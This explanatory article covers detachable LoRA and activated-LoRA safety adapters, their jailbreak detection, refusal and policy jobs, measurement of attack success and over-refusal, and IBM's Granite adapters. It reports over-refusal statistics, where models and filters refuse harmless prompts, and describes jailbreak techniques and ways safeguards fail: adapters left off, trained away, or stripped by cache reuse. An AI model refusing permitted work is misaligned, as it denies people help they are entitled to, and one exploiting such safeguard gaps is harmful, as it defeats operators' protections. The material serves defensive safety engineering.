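# Detachable safety, guardrail and policy adapters for language models

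## What is a safety adapter, and what jobs can it do?

A safety adapter is a small set of extra numbers that an operator attaches to a large language model to make it safer without changing the model's own weights (the billions of numbers its developer set during training). Depending on its training, the adapter may make the model flag a dangerous request, rewrite a harmful answer, refuse, or follow one company's content rules. An operator could instead retrain the whole model, which costs far more and can damage its other skills, or run a second model beside it as a guard, which takes extra memory and computing time. The adapter works inside the model already running, and the operator can remove it.

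In *Granite Switch 4.1 8B*, a public demonstration of IBM's Granite models, one model of eight billion parameters carries several adapters. A user enters a prompt and a requirement that the answer should meet. The model drafts an answer without access to the requirement. The software then switches on an adapter named requirement-check, which slightly changes the model's weights, and the model judges whether the draft meets the requirement. If the draft fails, the model writes another, until one passes or the attempts run out. Two more adapters then assess the final answer, one for how certain the model is of it and one for safety.

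Prompting a model to check its own work can be much less accurate than using an adapter. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* reports that the smaller 3B version of Granite 4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 51% when prompted to check whether an answer met its constraints, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With the adapter, it reached 84%. These are IBM's figures for its own product, and the task was instruction-following, not safety.

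### How LoRA works

Nearly all the adapters discussed here are LoRA adapters. LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation, the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft to make fine-tuning cheaper (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples). A language model consists largely of weight matrices, big tables of numbers. Each one takes in a list of numbers x and multiplies it to give an output, W0x. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry of W0. LoRA leaves W0 alone and adds a correction to it:

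W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA therefore has the same shape as W0, and the layer's output becomes W0x + BAx. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only A and B, while W0 stays frozen. B starts as all zeros, so the correction BAx is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before. In practice, a constant scales the correction up or down. *BaLoRA* (2026), which proposes a variant, still describes standard LoRA in these terms.

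A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A and B hold 32,768 each, so the adapter adds 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the original. At rank 32 it adds 262,144, or 1.56%. The adapter's share of the whole model is usually smaller, because developers tend to adapt only some of the matrices. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and a rank-8 adapter on two attention matrices in each layer adds about 4.2 million numbers, or roughly 0.06% of the model.

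Low rank limits what an adapter can do. At rank 8, the correction can change a layer's output in at most eight independent directions, however long it is trained. Hu and colleagues guessed that most fine-tuning needs only a few such directions, and found that on GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough. This suggests that a low rank may suffice for a narrow job such as returning yes or no, but it is less obvious that a few directions can represent everything an operator might mean by "safe".

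### Separate, switched or merged

A trained adapter can stay in its own file, and the server then computes W0x and BAx and adds them. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, but the adapters Hu and colleagues produced for it take up about 35 megabytes each, so storing a hundred customized versions takes about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

Separate storage also lets the server choose an adapter for each request, or for each step within a request, as in the Granite demonstration. IBM Research packages this as Granite Switch, which adds a layer to the model that turns adapters on and off when a special control token appears in the text. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) With ordinary LoRA, the model must reprocess the whole conversation after each switch because its weights have changed. IBM's activated LoRA avoids this by changing the weights only for the tokens that come after the switch.

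The operator can instead merge the adapter into the model by computing W0 + BA once and storing the result as the new weight matrix, then keeping or discarding the separate matrices. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and anyone who still has A and B can subtract BA to recover W0. But a merged adapter acts on every request, so a server can't easily apply different adapters to different users in the same batch.

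### The jobs

Detection is the most modest of these jobs. A checking adapter returns a verdict or a score without changing the answer, and the surrounding software determines what happens next. In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) trained one that reads a user's prompt and outputs "Y" if it looks like a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its rules, and "N" otherwise. Another of their adapters outputs a digit from 0 to 9 for the model's confidence in its own answer, where 0 stands for 5% and 9 for 95%.

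An adapter can also correct a harmful answer after the model has written it. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a router adapter sorts the model's answer by type of harm, such as profanity, social bias or violence, and an adapter for that harm writes a replacement. If the router detects no harm, the user gets the original answer.

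Refusal adapters change the answer itself, so they must be active from the start. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained one on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a safe reply. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the adapter reduced the share of successful attacks in one test set from 40% to 7.8% and lowered a mathematics score from 71.2 to 70.2. Training all the weights on the same data reduced successful attacks to almost zero but lowered the mathematics score to 60.4. The trade-off was worse on Mistral 7B, where the adapter lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by about 6%.

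Applying a policy is harder, because operators want different rules for different users. If each of n rules can be on or off, there are 2^n combinations, so eight rules would require 256 adapters. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained a second network that generates the matrices A and B from the chosen rules. With all rules on, the share of safe responses from a 7B reasoning model rose from 80% to 97.6%. Putting the rules in the prompt instead gave 93.6% and used more than three times as many tokens per query.

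The remaining job is to repair safety that fine-tuning has weakened. Many operators fine-tune a model for their own task, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can weaken its refusals even when the training data are harmless. The best-known remedy for adapters is *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which needs no training or data. It compares each layer of a finished task adapter with the change that turned the raw model into a safe chat model, and where the two differ too much, it projects the adapter's weights onto the safer direction.

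Safe LoRA and its relatives edit a task adapter and add no safety module, so they leave no separate part to switch on and are not, strictly speaking, safety adapters. They belong with the rest because they work on the same pair of matrices, and because an operator with a weakened model has to choose between them and methods that train a safety adapter and merge it in after task training.

### What can be attached can be left off

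An adapter can be removed, which is both its main attraction and its main weakness as a safeguard. It is useful because nobody has to rebuild the model when the rules change. Mou and colleagues trained refusal adapters in three rounds, adding new kinds of jailbreak each time, and the share of successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.3% to 1.5% with little loss elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues can add or drop a correcting adapter with only minor retraining of the router.

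But a checking adapter protects no one if the application never calls it or ignores its verdict. The Granite demonstration shows the user every draft, with the verdict in a separate bubble below, which is fine for a demonstration but would be a poor filter. IBM Research presents the base model's continued accessibility inside Granite Switch as an advantage, and for most purposes it is, but it also means that a request without the right control token reaches the model without the check.

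Merging closes this gap for people who can only send prompts to the model. It does much less against someone who holds the weights, because they can train the protection away or, if the original model is public, download that instead. The adapter design itself does not prevent this, though how well adapters resist a determined attacker is a separate question.

Removing a repaired task adapter restores the original model and its original refusals, because the danger came from the adapter. Unlike a missing refusal adapter, which leaves users less protected, a missing task adapter only makes the model worse at the task.

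### How researchers measure protection

The two basic measures of a checking adapter are its true positive rate, the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. The jailbreak detector that Greenewald and colleagues trained with activated LoRA had a true positive rate of 86.3% and a false positive rate of 1.3%.

Many papers give a single number, F1, which combines the true positive rate (recall) with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect detector scores 1. Unlike the true and false positive rates, F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of all prompts are attacks, the detector above has a precision of 98.5% and an F1 of 0.92. If only 100 prompts in 10,000 are attacks, which is probably nearer to ordinary use, the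 same detector catches 86 of them and also flags 129 harmless prompts, so its precision falls to 40% and its F1 to 0.55.

The usual measure of how well a model refuses harmful requests is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of those requests that it answers. A quick way to decide whether a response counts as an answer is to search it for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". If it contains none, it counts as a success for the attacker. Hsu and colleagues computed the ASR of Safe LoRA this way. The alternative is to have another language model judge the response.

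Keyword matching and judge models can give very different attack success rates (ASR). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models and got a mean ASR of 68.3% by keyword and 26.8% by judge model. For attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language, the figures were 96.0% and 2.7%. They read one model's 50 responses to those attacks, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Those 31 responses contained no refusal phrase, but they gave no harmful help either.

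Keyword tests can also mistake harmful answers for safe ones. Qi and colleagues describe a test that passed a model's instructions for smuggling drugs onto a plane because the answer contained the word "illegal". In their experiments, the two methods nearly agreed on a model whose refusals had collapsed (91% against 92%) but differed more on one with milder damage (45% against 32%). Most adapter studies deal with milder damage, so an ASR measured by keyword is somewhat suspect. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

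The harmfulness score comes from the same paper by Qi and colleagues. A judge model, originally GPT-4, reads the request, the response and the developer's usage policy, then rates the response from 1 (a refusal or deflection) to 5 (full compliance with the request). Papers usually report the average, but an average of 2 could mean that every response was vague and carried a warning, or that three-quarters were clean refusals and a quarter were fully harmful. It therefore helps to also have the harmfulness rate, which is the share of responses that score 5.

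None of these numbers would show whether a model refuses everything. To check for that, researchers measure over-refusal, most often with XSTest. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) provides 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It separates full refusals from partial ones, where the model objects and then answers. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

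That was in 2023, and the leading models now make very few errors on the test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models wrote refusals to 0.4–2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but to 15.2–45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. XSTest may still distinguish between the much smaller models that most adapter studies use, but a good score on it now proves little. It also matters which part of a system refuses. On another hard set of harmless prompts, a filter in front of Anthropic's Opus 5 blocked 17.4%, and the model itself refused only a further 6.2%. An operator who puts a checking adapter in front of a cautious model can expect their errors to add up in the same way.

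## How does activated LoRA check a conversation without rereading it?

By the time a checking adapter judges an answer, the base model has usually processed the system prompt, any documents, the user's messages and the answer itself, and the server still holds the results in memory. Activated LoRA (aLoRA) can reuse those results, so it only has to process the few tokens of the check itself.

### Attention and the KV cache

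A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer the token is a list of numbers, x, and the layer multiplies x by three weight matrices, WQ, WK and WV, to get the token's query, key and value. It then compares the query with the keys of all tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values, in which closer matches count for more:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

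The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. After further processing, the result becomes the token's x in the next layer.

Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so token 50's key and value stay the same whatever follows. The server can therefore compute them once and store them in the KV cache. To generate the next token, the model computes one new query, key and value in each layer and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache. Prefill is the first pass over a prompt, which fills the cache. Decoding is the token-by-token generation that follows.

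For long texts, the cache is large and takes noticeable time to build. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, measured its size and build time on Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model with 3.5 GB of weights. With 8,192 tokens of context, the cache took up 940 MB, and the prefill, which builds it, took about 0.4 seconds.

### Why an ordinary adapter invalidates the cache

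An ordinary LoRA adapter adds a correction ΔK = BA to WK. This changes every earlier token's key from WK·x to (WK + ΔK)·x, so the cached keys are wrong. The cached values are wrong for the same reason.

Adding ΔK·x to each stored key would correct the keys in the first layer only. The changed keys and values in that layer alter its output, so a different x enters the second layer, and the difference spreads through all the layers above. Even an adapter that changed only WQ would invalidate the cache from the second layer on. The server therefore has to run every token through the whole stack again, including the parts that the adapter doesn't touch. Running five different checks on one answer requires five prefills of the whole conversation and storage for five extra caches.

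Rajput tested ordinary adapters on the base model's cache despite the mismatch. On 500 school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. An adapter from a second training run lost only 0.8 points, which could be chance. On questions about supplied documents, the score did not fall with 700 tokens of context, but it fell by 6.6 points with about 2,000 tokens and by 4.5 with about 8,000. The adapters kept a surprising amount of their performance, but the loss is hard to predict, which is a good reason to train an adapter on the same kind of cache it will use.

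### The activated LoRA rule

The point in the text where an activated LoRA adapter switches on is called the invocation. For the keys, the rule of Greenewald and colleagues is:

- key = WK·x for tokens before the invocation
- key = (WK + ΔK)·x for tokens from the invocation onward

Queries and values follow the same rule, with their own corrections.

The cache remains valid because every internal state before the invocation is identical to the base model's. In the first layer, each token before the invocation has the same input x and the same weight matrices as in the base model, so its query, key and value are the same. It attends only to tokens that also precede the invocation, so its output is the same too. That output is the input to the second layer, so the same argument applies there and in every later layer. The adapter can therefore reuse the cache without approximation. Later tokens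 still have access to the whole conversation, because attention compares their adapted queries with the cached keys and combines the cached values.

Activated LoRA resembles a prompt that puts its instruction after the document instead of before it. The model processes the document without any information about the task, so one stored representation can serve many tasks. In their conference poster, Greenewald and colleagues hypothesize that modern models represent a text in a nearly universal way, which an adapter applied later can use for different purposes. If the base model dropped a detail that a check needs, the adapter cannot go back to the text for it.

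### What it saves

Suppose the cache holds 10,000 tokens and the check adds 20. The work in attention grows with the number of token pairs. aLoRA compares the 20 new tokens with the 10,000 old ones, which makes about 200,000 pairs in each layer. LoRA has to process all 10,020 tokens again, which makes about 100 million pairs, or half that if each token is compared only with itself and earlier tokens. The rest of the work grows with the number of tokens processed, which is 20 for aLoRA and 10,020 for LoRA. In theory, then, aLoRA does a few hundred times less work. It also adds only 20 tokens to the memory in use, while LoRA adds 10,020. With five adapters, the totals are 100 and 50,100.

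The measured gains are much smaller. Greenewald and colleagues timed seven models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote a 256-token answer, which an adapter then assessed in 16 tokens. With 250-token prompts, the adapter's step was 2 to 7 times faster with aLoRA than with LoRA. With the longest prompts, it was over 20 times faster for most models and 35 times faster at best. The whole pipeline sped up less, because the base model takes just as long to write its answer either way.

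The gap has two main causes. One is that a graphics processor handles thousands of prompt tokens in parallel, but processing even a single token uses all of the model's weights, which sets a minimum time. In Rajput's tests, which also reused a base cache, the first token took 30 milliseconds whether the context was 655 tokens or 8,000. Without reuse, it took 38 milliseconds for the short context and 486 for the long one. The speedup at 8,000 tokens was therefore about 16-fold, although the adapter processed one token instead of thousands.

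The other reason is that the adapter still has to generate its verdict one token at a time. For complete answers at 8,000 tokens, Rajput's speedup fell from 16x to 2.2x (582 milliseconds against 265). A detector that outputs a single letter should get closer to 16x than an adapter that writes sentences.

On a busy server, activated LoRA can save more time than calculations for a single request would predict. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, tested models of 8 to 123 billion parameters with batches of requests large enough to fill the cache. With prompts of 65,000 tokens, the adapter's step was up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA, and its first token came over 100 times sooner. Much of the time saved was waiting time, because ordinary LoRA's long prefills create a queue that also delays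 the requests behind them. Decoding was up to 21 times faster too, even though both kinds of adapter write the same number of tokens. Li and colleagues suspect that cache reuse leaves the data in a better order in memory. Another possible cause is that vLLM, the serving software they used, mixes pieces of one request's prefill into the decoding of others.

Both studies compare first calls, which are the worst case for LoRA. A LoRA checker that ran after every turn could keep its own cache of the earlier turns and process only the new text. aLoRA would then save less time, but it would still avoid the memory needed for separate caches.

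### Three ways to reuse the cache

In the simplest arrangement, the base model answers and an adapter checks the answer using the base model's cache. An adapter can also screen the user's prompt first, and if the prompt passes, the base model starts its answer from the cache filled during screening. The prompt needs prefilling anyway, so screening adds only the invocation and the verdict. The saving is greatest when several adapters check the same text, for instance for harm, factual accuracy and policy compliance, because they can all use one cache.

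The base model and other adapters can't reuse the cached keys and values for text that an adapter writes. Those tokens come after the invocation, so their keys and values are computed with the adapter's weights. If a later step needs the text, the server must prefill it again with that step's weights, which takes almost no compute for a one-word verdict.

Developers who manage the cache by hand have to keep the adapter's values out of the cache the base model uses. The documentation for PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training adapters, warns that calling the adapter leaves the cache "tainted" with adapted values. Its example code copies the cache first, so that the base model can continue from the clean copy.

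### Invocation and training

The adapter switches on at a short sequence of tokens that the software appends to the conversation. For the adapter that rates the model's certainty, Greenewald and colleagues used four tokens that open a new turn under the role name "certainty". The role name also works as a very short prompt. The adapted weights can gather information over these few tokens before producing the first token of the verdict, and this often improved results.

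PEFT searches the input for the last occurrence of the sequence, so an earlier copy, such as one a user typed, doesn't move the switching point as long as the software appends its own. Tokenization can also make the search fail. If the sequence consists of the tokens "b" and "c", but the tokenizer splits the text "abc" into "ab" and "c", the search finds nothing. The documentation recommends beginning and ending the sequence with special tokens, which the tokenizer never merges with neighbouring text.

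Normally the application decides when to call an adapter. Greenewald and colleagues note that the model itself could in principle write the invocation, but they didn't test this. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model could switch between two adapters on its own, and sometimes did better than a fixed rule that chose by file type. The tasks were synthetic and the results come from one training run. Most operators would presumably not want the model to decide when a safety check runs.

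Training is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each example consists of an input, such as a conversation with the base model's answer, and the output that the adapter should give. The software inserts the invocation sequence between the two and runs the tokens before it through the unchanged weights, as it does when the adapter is in use. Only the output tokens count towards the error. Greenewald and colleagues trained their practical adapters at rank 32 on the query, key and value matrices in every layer.

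That rank is higher than many ordinary adapters need. A LoRA adapter can change how the model encodes the conversation, so it can write the relevant facts into the earlier keys and values in a form that its own queries find easily. An aLoRA adapter can't change the earlier keys and values, so it must learn queries that pick out the right information from a general-purpose representation. Greenewald and colleagues found that this sometimes takes more capacity, though rank 32 was enough in most cases and none of their experiments went above it. The extra size has little effect on speed. In their timing tests, aLoRA at rank 32 was still faster than LoRA at rank 8 by the margins above.

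### Does accuracy suffer?

To test whether the restriction reduces accuracy, Greenewald and colleagues picked seven tasks at random from a public collection, after excluding those with very little data, very open-ended instructions or results no better than chance. They trained both kinds of adapter on four models with four ranks and five learning rates, for a total of 1,120 training runs. They chose the best setting on validation data and scored it on separate test data. The table gives aLoRA's accuracy minus LoRA's, in percentage points.

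| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali hate speech (choice) | +2.6 | +3.1 | +15.0 | +13.2 |
| Effects of events (choice) | +2.5 | −0.2 | +3.1 | +18.0 |
| Physics (choice) | +5.6 | −5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer science (choice) | −8.3 | +8.3 | −8.3 | 0 |
| Questions on social situations (free text) | +2.8 | +0.3 | +36.9 | −6.3 |
| Altering Hindi sentences (free text) | +5.1 | −34.4 | −50.9 | −2.9 |
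| Questions on Wikipedia articles (free text) | −2.6 | +1.6 | −6.8 | −7.4 |

On average LoRA was ahead by 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). Greenewald and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither method has a consistent advantage, but the results are too noisy to prove that the two are equal. The computer science test, for example, has only about a dozen questions, so a single answer moves the score by more than 8 points. The average also obscures some large losses. On the Hindi task, aLoRA lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score from 98% to 64% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 86% to 35%.

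The type of task may matter. aLoRA scored 3.1 points higher on average when the adapter had to choose among fixed options, but LoRA scored 5.4 points higher on average across the free-text results in the table. The two bad Hindi results account for all of that 5.4-point gap, so it is weak evidence. Still, Li and colleagues also describe a slight loss on more complex tasks with longer outputs. A checking adapter mostly chooses among fixed options, the type of task where aLoRA did better.

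Results were more consistent for the practical adapters. On Granite 3.2 8B, Greenewald and colleagues compared aLoRA with LoRA adapters that IBM had already tuned carefully. When the task was to decide whether a set of documents could answer a question, aLoRA's F1 score (averaged over the two possible verdicts) was 82.2 against LoRA's 77.4 on one benchmark and 86.2 against 86.1 on another. When the task was to rewrite a question for a search engine, the share of relevant passages among the top five results was 54% with aLoRA and 56% with LoRA. aLoRA's certainty scores were about as good as LoRA's, and its jailbreak detector was slightly less accurate.

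Refusal could be a harder case than detection. In *KV-Cache Patching* (October 2026), Loos and Eberle trained ordinary LoRA adapters for 12 behaviours on three models of up to 8 billion parameters, then swapped caches between each adapted model and its base. When the adapted model ran on the base model's cache, it mostly lost habits such as refusing every request or answering in German. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format largely survived if only the cache of the prompt came from the base model. LoRA seems to write a habit like refusal into the representation of the prompt, which aLoRA leaves unchanged. An adapter trained under the aLoRA rule might well learn to refuse another way, since it can't change that representation, but these experiments didn't test that. Loos and Eberle warn that serving a fine-tuned model on its base model's cache can remove safety behaviour that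 its developers intended.

### Support in vLLM

A production server handles many requests at once and has to determine which parts of its cache a new request can use. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, stores the cache in small blocks and gives each one a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens, the previous block's hash and some extra details. If a new request produces the same hash, the server reuses the block. By default, the extra details include the adapter's identity, so each adapter's cache is kept separate from the base model's.

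Li and colleagues changed this for aLoRA by leaving the adapter's identity out of the hash for blocks from before the invocation. Those blocks therefore match the base model's blocks and those of every other aLoRA adapter. The hash for blocks with tokens from after the invocation still includes the adapter's identity. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, 84% of the input to the adapter's call was already in the cache, compared with none for LoRA.

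The server must also apply the right weights to each token. In the adapted layers, the modified vLLM computes the output both with and without the correction. A mask of ones and zeros then selects the uncorrected output for tokens before the invocation and the corrected output for the rest. The mask covers a whole batch, so requests that invoke different adapters at different points can run together, alongside ordinary LoRA requests.

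This method works only while the conversation's cache stays in memory. When Li and colleagues sent 500 requests at a rising rate, the speedup grew at first and then fell for the longer prompts, because memory filled up and the server began overwriting cached blocks that later calls needed. Operators with long documents and heavy traffic, who need the speedup most, could lose most of it.

A different kind of risk is reusing a cached block that the wrong adapter produced. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) examines three add-ons that let several vLLM servers share one cache, and finds that all three identify blocks by the prompt's tokens alone. They drop the adapter's identity, so a request can receive keys and values that different weights produced. A safety check could then return a wrong verdict with no error message.

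### Granite Switch

IBM's *Granite Switch*, released in 2026, downloads a Granite model and the chosen adapter libraries and combines them into one checkpoint, the set of files that a server loads. It accepts ordinary LoRA adapters but uses the activated version where both exist. The ready-made checkpoint for the smallest model contains 12 adapters, four of them from the Guardian library for safety, factuality and policy checks.

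According to IBM's model card, which antonpuz reposted in *Granite Switch 4.1 3B Preview*, the switching layer sits below all the others. It uses attention to detect an adapter's control token and assigns a number to every position in the text, such as 0, 0, 0, 4, 4. Zero stands for the base weights alone and 4 for the fourth adapter. The layers above use these numbers to add the matching correction at each position. The developer only has to pass the adapter's name with the request, and the chat template inserts the token.

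An adapter in this system works only from the base model's keys and values, never from another adapter's. One adapter can still build on another's output, but only after the base weights have reprocessed that output as text. This lets different teams train and test their adapters separately and combine them later without joint training, as IBM emphasizes.

IBM's demonstration runs the same series of document questions on two versions of the model, one with activated adapters and one with ordinary adapters. The activated version reused cached results for 73% of its input and took 0.64 seconds to produce a first token. The ordinary version reused 7% and took 2.08 seconds. The difference is a factor of about three on one workload that IBM chose, and it may be a better guide to everyday use than the factors of 35 and 58 from the long-prompt tests. IBM also says the adapters have no memory or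 latency overhead, which can't be literally true because each check has to process its own tokens and generate a verdict, and the adapters' weights take up some memory.

### Where it does not work

Activated LoRA needs access to the model's weights and control over the server that runs it. A company that uses a closed model through an API can't attach an adapter or reuse the model's cache unless the provider offers this.

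The company could run a Granite model of its own and have its adapters check the closed model's answers. But one model can't use another's keys and values, so Granite would first have to process the whole conversation, as a separate guard model would. Further checks on the same conversation would then take little computation. Some adapters wouldn't work in this role. The certainty adapter, for example, estimates how likely its own base model is to be right, and Greenewald and colleagues note that it can't rate answers from other models. A new version of the base model causes the same difficulty, because its weights differ and the old caches and adapters don't work with it.

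An aLoRA adapter also can't be merged into the model's weights, because its correction applies to some tokens and not to others, and no single weight matrix can contain it. PEFT returns an error if a developer tries. An operator who wants protection that nobody can switch off therefore needs another method. Li and colleagues also left out Mamba because reusing a cache is more complicated in that design, which compresses the earlier text into a running summary instead of storing keys and values for each token.

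Operators who already have ordinary adapters can share part of the cache without retraining them. Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026), in *LRAgent*, found that when different adapters process the same text, the part of each cached value that comes from the base weights is nearly the same (a cosine similarity of 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means the same direction). Their system stores that part once and compresses each adapter's own contribution to r numbers per token in each layer, where r is the adapter's rank. This saves memory and keeps accuracy close to that of separate caches, but each adapter must still process the whole text once unless all the adapters were trained with the same matrix A. *ForkKV* (2026) divides the cache in a similar way.

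## How accurate are IBM's Granite safety adapters?

In tests by IBM's researchers, accuracy varied a lot from one Granite adapter to another. The better of two jailbreak detectors caught 90% of attacks and flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, but an adapter for spotting unanswerable questions found only 37% of them in a realistic setting. Both adapters are for Granite 3.2, a model from 2025, so these results are only a rough guide to the adapters IBM offers now.

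### From one adapter to three libraries

IBM's model card *Granite 3.0 8B Instruct* describes an experimental adapter from December 2024 that performed three checks. The safety check returned "Y" if the user's prompt was unsafe, for instance because it involved violence, threats, sexual content or a request for private information. The hallucination check returned "Y" if the documents behind the model's answer did not support it. The certainty check returned a digit from 0 to 9.

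IBM found that one adapter could do all three jobs as well as three separate adapters, based on 400 randomly chosen examples per job. But those examples came from each job's own data set, so the test is weak evidence of how well the adapter would handle unfamiliar attacks. IBM advised against using it in real deployments.

Later adapters do one job each. Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) released five of them for Granite 3.2 8B in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for relevant passages and the model answers from them. Three adapters check for certainty, hallucination and whether the passages can answer the question. The other two rewrite the user's question for the search and add citations to the answer. In a companion paper, Greenewald and colleagues trained activated versions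 of several of these and added a jailbreak detector.

In 2026 IBM Research released three Granite Libraries for all the Granite 4.1 models. The RAG Library covers document tasks, the Core Library covers certainty and requirement checks, and the Guardian Library covers safety, factuality and policy. For the Core Library, IBM provides separate adapters for the 3, 8 and 30 billion parameter models. IBM also signs the files cryptographically, so an operator can verify that nobody has altered a check since its release (*Granite Core Library*). IBM has since released a newer generation, Granite 4.2, which will need its own adapters (*Granite 4.2 Language Models*).

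### Jailbreaks

Greenewald and colleagues trained their jailbreak detector on 40,000 harmful and harmless prompts from public and private collections. They focused on what they call social hacking, in which the attacker tries to talk the model into misbehaving, for example by giving it an invented role. The training did not target attacks that hide the request in a code, exploit special tokens or overload the model with text. The detector judges each prompt on its own, so it isn't designed for attacks spread over several messages.

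The test used 3,282 prompts from data sets not used in training. The activated detector caught 86.3% of the attacks and flagged 1.3% of the harmless prompts. The ordinary LoRA detector caught 89.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.1% of the harmless prompts. The overall accuracies (92.5% and 94.3%) imply that about half the prompts, roughly 1,640, were attacks, so the activated detector would have missed about 225 attacks and the LoRA detector about 167.

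Greenewald and colleagues describe this as very little difference. That is true of the false alarms, about 21 against 18, but the activated detector missed a third more attacks, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap in samples this large. An operator who cares more about missed attacks than about speed might reasonably prefer the ordinary adapter.

The 1.3% false positive rate may also be optimistic. The harmless prompts came from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, few of which look like attacks. The rate would probably be higher on a site whose users write crime fiction or ask about computer security.

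Real traffic also contains far fewer attacks than the test did. The table applies the measured rates to 10,000 prompts.

| Attacks among 10,000 prompts | Attacks caught (aLoRA) | Harmless prompts flagged (aLoRA) | Alarms that are right (aLoRA) | Alarms that are right (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,315 | 65 | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 863 | 117 | 88% | 90% |
| 100 | 86 | 129 | 40% | 45% |
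| 10 | 9 | 130 | 6% | 8% |

For the activated detector, half the alarms are right when about one prompt in 67 is an attack. Below that, most alarms are false.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the application does with flagged prompts. With 100 attacks in 10,000 prompts, blocking every flagged prompt would stop 86 attacks but also reject 129 harmless requests, which many businesses would not accept. False alarms are much less of a problem if the operator sends flagged prompts to a slower, more careful guard, which then has to check only 215 prompts instead of 10,000. That guard still can't catch the 14 attacks that were never flagged.

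### Certainty

The certainty adapter rates the model's answer on a ten-step scale from 5% to 95%. It can also give a score before the model answers, which lets an application send hard questions to a larger model.

No human wrote the training targets. Greenewald and colleagues produced them in four steps:

1. The base model answered questions from a large collection of question-answering data sets, and each answer received a label, correct or incorrect.
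2. The researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct, let it generate one token, and saved the model's internal state for that token.
3. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from this state whether the answer was correct, and adjusted its probabilities to match the actual success rates.
4. They rounded the probe's probabilities to the ten values and trained the adapter to reproduce them.

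The adapter is therefore a more convenient copy of the probe. On test data, its score differed from the probe's by an average of 0.49 steps in the activated version and 0.50 in the LoRA version, or about 5 percentage points. These differences would stay small even if the probe were wrong.

A better test is the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares the scores with reality. It groups the answers by their stated certainty and measures how far each group's certainty is from the share of its answers that are correct:

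ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − certainty_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If 100 answers have a certainty of 75% and 70 of them are correct, that group's gap is 0.05. Danilevsky and colleagues measured the error on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, which they had kept out of training. The LoRA adapter's error averaged 0.064 and was 0.10 in its worst subject, while the base model's averaged 0.20 and was 0.60 in its worst subject.

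That is a large improvement, but calibration only describes how well scores match accuracy across groups of answers. Among 100 answers scored at 95%, about five should be wrong, and the scores can't identify which five. Well-calibrated scores can also be uninformative. A model that is right 75% of the time could score every answer at 75% and have a calibration error of zero, but those scores would be useless for finding its mistakes.

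Danilevsky and colleagues list further limits of the certainty scores. An honest "I don't know" may score very low because it isn't a correct answer. An answer that isn't in the documents can score high if the model knows it from training. Scores may also be surprising on questions designed to fool the adapter. Certainty has little to do with harm, since accurate instructions for something dangerous would probably score high. For safety, the adapter is mainly useful against confident errors.

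### Answers that the documents do not support

The hallucination adapter reads a conversation, its source passages and the final answer, which the software has already split into numbered sentences. For each sentence, it returns a range on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high value means the passages support the sentence. It can also mark a sentence as too short to judge.

Danilevsky and colleagues generated training conversations about public documents and labelled the answers automatically with natural language inference, a technique for testing whether one text follows from another. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but the adapter may learn the technique's mistakes.

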